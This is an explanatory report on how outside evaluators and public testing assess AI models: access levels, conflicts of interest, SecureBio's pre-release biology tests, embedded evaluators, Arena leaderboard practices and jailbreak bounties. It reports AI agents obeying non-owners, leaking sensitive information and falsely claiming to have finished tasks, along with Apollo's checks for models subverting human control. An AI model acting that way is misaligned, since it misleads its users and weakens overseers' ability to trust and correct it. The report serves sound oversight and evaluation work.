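An outside evaluator could run the same tests on two companies' models and would have less reason than either company to favour one. But the developer usually invites the evaluator, supplies the model and sets the deadline, and readers often learn little about these terms. "Transparency is quite poor overall right now," Conrad Stosz says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Stosz works at Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations in the field.

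Before relying on an outside result, a reader should find out who chose the evaluator and who paid for the work. The reader should also find out which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and how much access and time the evaluator had. The reader also needs to know who could edit the report and what the published version leaves out.

Staufer, Yang, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Audit Cards* that evaluators publish this context in a fixed form with six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they set out to examine, what methods they used, what they had access to, how they protected the process from interference, and how others can review the work. They found that most of the 20 evaluation reports they checked left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. Without these access details,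 a reader can't tell whether an evaluator found no problems because the model is safe or because they tested only its best-protected version.

### Levels of access

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers choose the form of access outside evaluators get. The options range from the product anyone can buy to the company's own records.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out | What it can miss |
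|---|---|---|
| The public product | What ordinary users encounter | Problems that someone should have caught before release |
| The launch version before release, with every safeguard on | Whether the safeguards work together | Whether any one of them would hold if the others failed |
| The same model with the classifiers off | Whether training taught the model to refuse | What it could do if it didn't refuse |
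| A version with neither classifiers nor trained refusals | The model's underlying ability | How the finished product responds |
| Weights, training data, logs, internal test results and staff | Why the model behaves as it does, and what it has done inside the company | Whatever the company holds back or the evaluator has no time to read |

An evaluator usually needs several of these at once, since each leaves a gap that another can fill.

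The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that some dangers can't be detected just by sending a model questions and reading its answers. It therefore supports a draft European act that would let officials inspect a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and anything the developer's employees can see.

Outside evaluators often have to take a developer's internal information on trust. When METR reviewed Mythos 5.1, for example, it could judge whether Anthropic's material supported the company's conclusion, but it could not confirm most of the scores.

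Outside evaluators can also have too little time to review all the material they are given. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in the end. Their access was generous by the standards of the field, but they had so much to read that they read only part of it themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

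### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Stosz and colleagues from several evaluation organisations wrote *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of the conditions to criticise them. Section 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model the evaluator is testing. Under Section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist's specific questions include whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".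 The evaluator must also disclose any stake that such a competitor holds in it.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard to its own tests of biological risk. SecureBio groups its practices under five headings:

| Area | What SecureBio undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Ask for versions without safety filters or safety training, list the versions it received, and tell readers if its access was insufficient |
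| Conflicts of interest | Disclose whether the company paid, refuse funding that depends on the results, and disclose other relevant conflicts |
| Analytic autonomy | Choose its own methods and control the analysis and writing of its public reports |
| Methods and results | State which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | Withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and indicate whether this materially affects the conclusions |

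Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for it to redact. They can't use redactions to conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some work and accepts no money for other work, so a reader has to check how each report was funded.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. They can fall short of a condition and still publish, as long as readers can see the shortfall. A completed checklist is therefore more like a declaration than a certificate, and its answers matter more than the fact that it was completed.

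According to SecureBio's disclosure, as reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Four days is long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to try better prompts and tools when the model fails, or to follow up an odd result. Any finding that Astra could not do something is therefore especially weak. Comparisons with another company's model are also unreliable if the evaluator had a month to test the other model.

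SecureBio's experience was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

### A weakness found before release

SecureBio had longer to evaluate Astra's successor. The evaluators received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, still fewer than the 20 in AEF-1. It had the updated versions for only six of those 15 days.

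SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of the same underlying model. In one, OpenAI had turned off the biological classifiers. A "railfree" version had neither those classifiers nor the model's own trained refusals in biology. Others had the full safeguards of the finished product.

One of the tests measured how often the model refused to help with a hazardous biological task:

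| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full product safeguards (three versions) | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

Earlier models that SecureBio tested without classifiers, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every such request, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused hardly any. It sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to harmful uses.

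A test of the finished product would have missed the problem because the classifiers blocked every request. The model's own refusals still matter, since an attacker may find a way past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied the updated version.

An outside test led OpenAI to change a model before the public could use it, which is probably the best thing such a test can achieve. The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying weakness, because the updated version's 100% refusal rate came from the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, after SecureBio had told the company about it. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests and keeps some tasks entirely private, which reduces the risk that a company fixes only what the tests cover. Even so, the 100% refusal rate applies to only one kind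 of request.

SecureBio found mixed changes in ability and no clear jump. On a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens and worse on two other biology tests. These scores exclude questions the model refused. That makes sense for measuring knowledge, but two models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets of questions.

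SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch. OpenAI had the findings when it decided to release the model, but its first customers did not have SecureBio's own account of them.

### What the main evaluators cover

SecureBio specialises in biology. Four other organisations appear often in discussions of outside testing. Two are government bodies: UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

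| | What it tests | What it publishes | What readers may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI systems can do unaided, how much they speed up AI research, and the risks from agents inside companies | Its own reports, with disclosures about access and conflicts; some reviews appear in a developer's system card | Company material that it examines in confidence |
| Apollo Research | Whether models deceive people or secretly work against their developers | Findings in developers' cards; two reports planned from its work inside OpenAI | Evidence that OpenAI considers confidential |
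| UK AISI | Misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, effects on people and society, autonomy, and safeguards | Research, testing tools and guidance; results on some models | Details behind findings that a developer only summarises |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Abilities and security of models, with biology tests from SecureBio | Evaluations of some models | Much of what it learns from unreleased US models |

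Outside evaluators test for different things, so their results can't substitute for one another. A long time horizon in METR's tests doesn't show whether the model would deceive its user. Apollo tests for deception, but its results can't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a much broader set of priorities, including whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

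A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs their permission to test most models before release. In September 2025, the US Center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. NIST has also started a programme to evaluate models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind data should guard against contamination.

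Government and private tests overlap. SecureBio won a contract from the US Center and is part of a consortium that will develop tests for the European Commission over three years. The consortium plans to include SecureBio's virology test, which leading developers already use, in the Commission's assessments. Using the same test makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in its questions would mislead everyone who relies on it. If a company, a nonprofit and a government all reach the same conclusion, a reader should therefore check whether they all used SecureBio's questions.

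Governments have started to agree on methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) is a group of nine countries and the European Union that began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In July it completed its first best-practice document, which UK AISI (2026) says is meant to support third-party evaluators. Members discussed third-party evaluation, including the open problems in testing AI agents, with companies and civil society groups in Seoul that month.

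The document covers automated evaluations, in which software gives a model tasks and collects the results. These are the easiest kind of test to standardise. The document is less useful for a study of human volunteers or an investigation of a company's records, and it can't make a developer give an evaluator more time.

### Money, jobs and future access

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California lawmaker behind two new state laws on evaluators, sees as a possible conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds shares in a company and the hope of a later job there as possible sources of bias.

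An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the companies whose models it tests. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies or their employees. But it has access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledges that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. If it published a harsh report, it could lose the access it needs for the next one.

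METR also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. These disclosures don't show that METR softened any finding, and marking it down for them would favour evaluators that don't disclose their ties.

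Bak-Coleman is much more critical of the whole field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to one another. He points to people who have moved between companies, charities and evaluators, and to funding from donors in the effective altruism movement, which has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI.

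Bak-Coleman's second essay is more useful to someone reading a report because it tests the wording of AEF-1 against specific cases. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it would miss someone who left last month or has a job offer. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". He contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

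Another gap is that Section 2.2 rules out control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation but not by a competitor, whose stake would only have to be disclosed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But a reader would want to know whether Anthropic still holds its stake, since an investor in Goodfire could gain from a bad report on OpenAI.

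He is right about the employment question, and the Forum could fix it by adding a time limit like PNAS's. His strongest example also shows that disclosure can work when a checklist question fails. He found the job talks by following a link to METR's disclosures, and besides its specific questions, AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. Readers should therefore read the explanations next to a checklist and not just count the yes and no answers.

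Stricter rules would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluations, argued that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is a good reason to allow past ties, but it doesn't justify leaving them undisclosed. Two American heart associations compromise by letting experts with relevant company ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

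As long as companies choose their evaluators, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and no disclosure rule can remove that incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and argued for laws that require outside evaluations.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a much closer form of evaluation. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's.

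Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture referred to the press releases. Accenture has staff and experience in auditing large organisations, and it may be able to keep its evaluators apart from the team promoting Anthropic's tools. But an adverse finding could hurt the other team's sales, so readers need to know how Accenture separates the two.

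Days later, on 18 September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. No AI company should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
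- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redaction should be limited in time and purpose.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should continue in that event.
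- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions to protect customers and other third parties.

If Accenture's other work for Anthropic is significant, it appears to break the first condition. Many of the signatories work for organisations that could win embedded contracts themselves, so they have an interest in excluding large consulting firms. The condition is still sensible, and it would also apply to the nonprofits if they started selling services to the companies.

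OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI says that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on the evaluation's needs.

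Apollo has published its terms in unusual detail. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims form an argument that an outsider can check step by step, unlike a list of test scores. They also depend on one another. If the fourth were false, for example, Apollo would have less reason to trust the third, because an attempt might have gone unnoticed.

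OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If something is redacted, Apollo can explain how that affects what it can conclude. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects readers from rumour, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that might embarrass it. When the reports appear, the number and subject of any refusals to confirm will deserve as much attention as the conclusions.

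The other agreements have different terms. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee has. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. That could make the models safer, but it is partly consulting, and an evaluator that helps to fix a model must later judge the results of its own advice.

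Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest of its own, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI. The article is heavily critical, but its account of Apollo's work is consistent with the terms Apollo published. Under those terms, Apollo still gets four months inside the company, compared with the four working days SecureBio had with the first Astra, so Apollo's evaluation could produce much better evidence even with its restrictions.

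Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. An outsider can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but if staff believe that speaking openly is risky, they will tell embedded evaluators less, even when the evaluators' contracts allow those conversations.

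### Why companies limit access

Developers have serious reasons for some of these limits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, agrees that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the company lacks. But its members treat the timing and depth of an assessment as the developer's decision. OpenAI takes the same approach in its Preparedness Framework. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI commits to outside tests of its safeguards if it judges that a release warrants them and high-quality testing is available. They gave the framework 25% for having outsiders replicate the company's evaluations, because it contains no clear commitment to this.

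Security is the strongest reason. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused none of the hazardous requests in SecureBio's test. Each organisation with access to such a version is another place where someone could steal or misuse it, and a small nonprofit will rarely have the defences of a large technology company. With support from Google, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, examined these risks for closed models.

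*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists ways to reduce the danger without refusing access. Evaluators could use company-managed devices, work in limited sessions, pass background checks and have their activity logged. But a company that controls the devices and logs may also learn what the evaluators are looking for. The paper warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too comfortable with the company over repeated visits.

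Confidentiality is a reasonable concern too. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the same evaluators also examine its rivals. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months. A company can fairly ask METR to leave training methods out of a report. It's much harder to justify withholding how many days METR had, which versions it tested or which questions it couldn't answer, since these details wouldn't help a competitor much.

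An evaluator should test the version that customers will get, but developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. SecureBio received the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November. If OpenAI had given it 20 business days with those versions, the release would have slipped from 17 November into December, an expensive delay for a company that competes on monthly releases. Earlier access to unfinished versions is a workable compromise, and it gave OpenAI time to act on SecureBio's warning. The evaluator then needs a few days at the end to repeat its most important tests on the final version.

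A good reason for limiting an evaluation doesn't make its results any stronger. If security concerns keep an evaluator away from the unprotected model, the evaluator's report can't support a claim about what that model is able to do. The developer can narrow its claim to match, or bring the evaluator on site to run the missing test.

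## Using evidence from public testing

Once a model is on sale, people can test it without waiting for the developer to invite them. They do this in three main ways, which support different conclusions about safety:

| Kind of testing | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference voting | Which of two answers users like better | Whether the answer is true, or could harm someone else |
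| Challenges and bounties | That somebody could get past a particular safeguard | That nobody could, if everyone who tried failed |
| Flaws reported after release | That a failure happens in real use | How often it happens, or whether a rival's model fails more |

### How votes become ratings

The best-known voting site is Arena, where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, with academic backing, and is now a company that has raised $150 million, according to Arena.

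Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking sports teams, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, its expected chance of winning a vote between them, leaving ties aside, is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

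If model A leads by 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75 and 1/(1 + 0.75) is about 0.57, so model A should win about 57% of the votes. A 100-point lead implies 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%. The predictions depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change them.

Arena lists a model after it has received at least 1,000 votes. If the model's opponents are about as good as it is, the 95% margin of error on its share of those votes is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to about 22 rating points. Two new models with that many votes each would have to be about 30 points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the gap. Arena therefore prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in everyone's scores. If two models' spreads overlap,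 the order in which they are listed is only weak evidence of which is better.

### Why a preferred answer can be wrong or unsafe

Most people who ask a medical question can't tell which of two confident answers is right, so they may vote for the clearer or friendlier one. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions will probably prefer a model that supplies them over one that refuses. A developer could therefore gain votes by making its model more sycophantic or less cautious.

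Votes also reflect things that have little to do with the answer. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added terms to its calculation to cancel both effects. It also discards votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, but it can't correct for an error in an answer that no voter noticed.

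*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users making typical requests, not how models perform in long, consequential work. This criticism is fair for most questions of fact, but too harsh for requests whose results people can check themselves, such as a request for a web page. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, grew suspicious when a Gemini model he had found disappointing ranked far above the rest. One person's experience proves little, but a buyer whose work differs from the typical voter's could easily find a top-ranked model disappointing too.

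### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience there prompted the study.

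The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. The paper counts 27 such versions from Meta in early 2025, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images brought its total to 43.

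When a developer publishes only the best of many scores, luck can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise. The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers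 assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

Arena's estimate of the effect of luck alone looks about right. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average, and with 3,000 votes each, about 13. But a company's versions differ. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That argument holds only if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. A company that tries 27 versions can find the one those voters like best, while a rival that enters only one has to guess which version they would prefer.

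Arena's voters rated a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that readers couldn't get. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the models' answers, and added the version that people could download from Hugging Face.

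Access to data was unequal too. Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all the data through comparisons that included their models, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) shared about 30% and 41 fully open-source models shared about 9%. Arena objected to the 9% figure and put open models at 40.9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

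The data is useful because voters' prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the second copy did slightly worse than the first. Arena points out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment can't show how much a rating based on human votes would rise. But the results suggest that a company can make a model much better at Arena's kind of question without improving it in general.

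Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Old votes still count toward the ranking even as the mix of questions changes. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed by task, retiring one of them before the mix of tasks shifted changed the final ranking.

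### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them. The right-hand column comes from Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena sends private results only to the developer, which can withdraw the model. Once tests of a public model begin, Arena always publishes the score |
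| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time | Companies can test several, as far as Arena's system allows, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show voters the least-tested models more often | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and the calculation reweights the votes |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

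The practice that drew the most criticism is therefore still allowed. In its reply, Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions. It has done so, which at least tells readers what to expect. Arena still gives developers the conversations from private tests, so a company that tests more versions gets more data.

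The main protection is that, since September 2025, Arena has labeled a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. It removes the label after enough new votes. Arena originally proposed labeling only models from companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and removing the label after 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Cautious readers can wait until the label is removed before relying on a score.

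Arena also has rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a score before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and must release the model within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the score. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allowed a company to choose the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) for a public model. The current policy does not include that permission.

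In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents, based not only on votes but on what happens when people give them real work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers about a million sessions and 69 models. It puts GPT-6 Astra at 1,279 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,263, both at maximum effort. This is a comparison of the two models by the same outside body, which neither company's card provides. The index combines four measures: task completion, users' praise and complaints, how well the model takes correction, and how reliably it uses the command line. The voting formula above may not apply to this mixture, so it is not a safe way to convert the 16-point gap into a chance of winning. Arena also changed how it measures two of the four in September and October, so older scores may not be comparable with November's.

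Arena introduced the Alignment Index, its most relevant addition for safety, on 8 October. It checks real agent sessions for failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. This is much closer to an alignment evaluation than a vote is, and models are less likely to treat real work as a test. But most users bring ordinary work, so a good score provides little evidence about how a model behaves under attack, or about failures too rare to appear in the sample.

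### Challenges and bounties

In a bounty, a company pays people who find a way past its safeguards. OpenAI has run several bounties for biology, all for finding a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a fixed set of dangerous questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to clear five questions. Testing of GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that only specialists invited by OpenAI and applicants it had vetted could take part, and that all of them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 9 July, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The company didn't say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

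Without those two facts, the bounty is evidence that OpenAI looked for weaknesses, but not that its safeguards are strong. The larger prize doesn't indicate how strong they are, because a company might raise it after nobody won or after somebody won too easily. Because of the non-disclosure agreement, outsiders will probably hear about results only if OpenAI publishes them.

*Agents of Chaos*, a research exercise rather than a bounty, reported fuller results. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with a group of AI agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and, in several cases, reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The paper also describes some failed attacks, which bounties seldom make public. The researchers chose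 the 11 cases as representative examples, so the number isn't a failure rate and can't be compared with another exercise's count.

Even well-reported challenges don't produce a ranking of models, because their rules differ. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten for GPT-5. The GPT-5 program also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several prompts, which is easier than finding one prompt that works for all of them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set only five questions and tested the model only in its Codex desktop application. If someone won the bounty for one model and nobody won it for another, the difference in rules could be the reason.

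The number of participants could also change the result. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 33% with 20 participants (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about 98% with 200, even though the safeguard is the same. Skill, time and prize money have similar effects, so a company's safeguard may look weaker because the company attracted better attackers.

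A successful jailbreak is easier to interpret than a failed attempt, because it proves that the safeguard can fail, no matter who found it or how many others tried. The reader still needs to know how much skill it took, whether the answers it produced would have helped anyone do harm, and whether the company has fixed the weakness.

### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

Users and researchers notice many flaws outside organised challenges. Whether the public hears about these flaws depends partly on how companies treat the people who look for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. Testing a safeguard often means asking for something the company's rules forbid, so a careful researcher can look the same as someone misusing the model.

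The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind. This lack of protection affects the evidence as well as the researchers. If a company bans testers, a lack of reported flaws may only mean that people have stopped looking or stopped telling anyone. A company that welcomes reports will collect more of them, and could look less safe than a rival that discourages them.

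Protecting researchers would do more good if they also had a shared way to report flaws. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others, but a researcher who finds one has to work out which companies to tell and how. With a coordinated system, the researcher could file one report giving the model version, the settings and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The system would send it to every affected developer, and they would have time to fix the flaw before the details became public, as software companies often do with security faults. Reports in a common format would also let outsiders see whether the same failure recurs in new models.

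Developers have so far done more to offer bounties than to provide general protection for researchers. Besides its biology programme, OpenAI runs one bounty for safety and another for security, and Anthropic pays for reports of ways to get round its safeguards. These programmes give researchers permission to test, but the company decides what is in scope and, in private programmes, who can take part.

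In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection, but only for systems whose owners adopt it. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting outside testers, though that doesn't make the terms less useful to researchers. CyberScoop reported that the framework builds on a 2022 decision by the US Department of Justice not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That decision doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Much AI safety testing, such as checking whether a model gives dangerous advice, also isn't security research in the ordinary sense.

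### Finding harm after release

Public testing often finds problems late. By the time someone reports a flaw, other people may already have used it. A developer can usually add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. For the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, even one success before the fix could cause unacceptable harm. Public testing therefore can't replace dangerous-capability evaluations before release. Releasing a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with Astra, reduces the harm from a late discovery, but it also means fewer people are looking for problems.

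Some failures are so rare that only public use will reveal them. Suppose a model deletes a user's files once in every 100,000 sessions. A developer that ran 10,000 realistic tests before release would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. In a million sessions of public use, it would happen about ten times, and the developer would learn of it if one of the affected users worked out what had gone wrong and had somewhere to report it.

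## Reporting evaluations in a standard format

Many comparisons between models fail because a tester left out a detail. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has two published scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers had used different harnesses, which nobody could tell from the scores.

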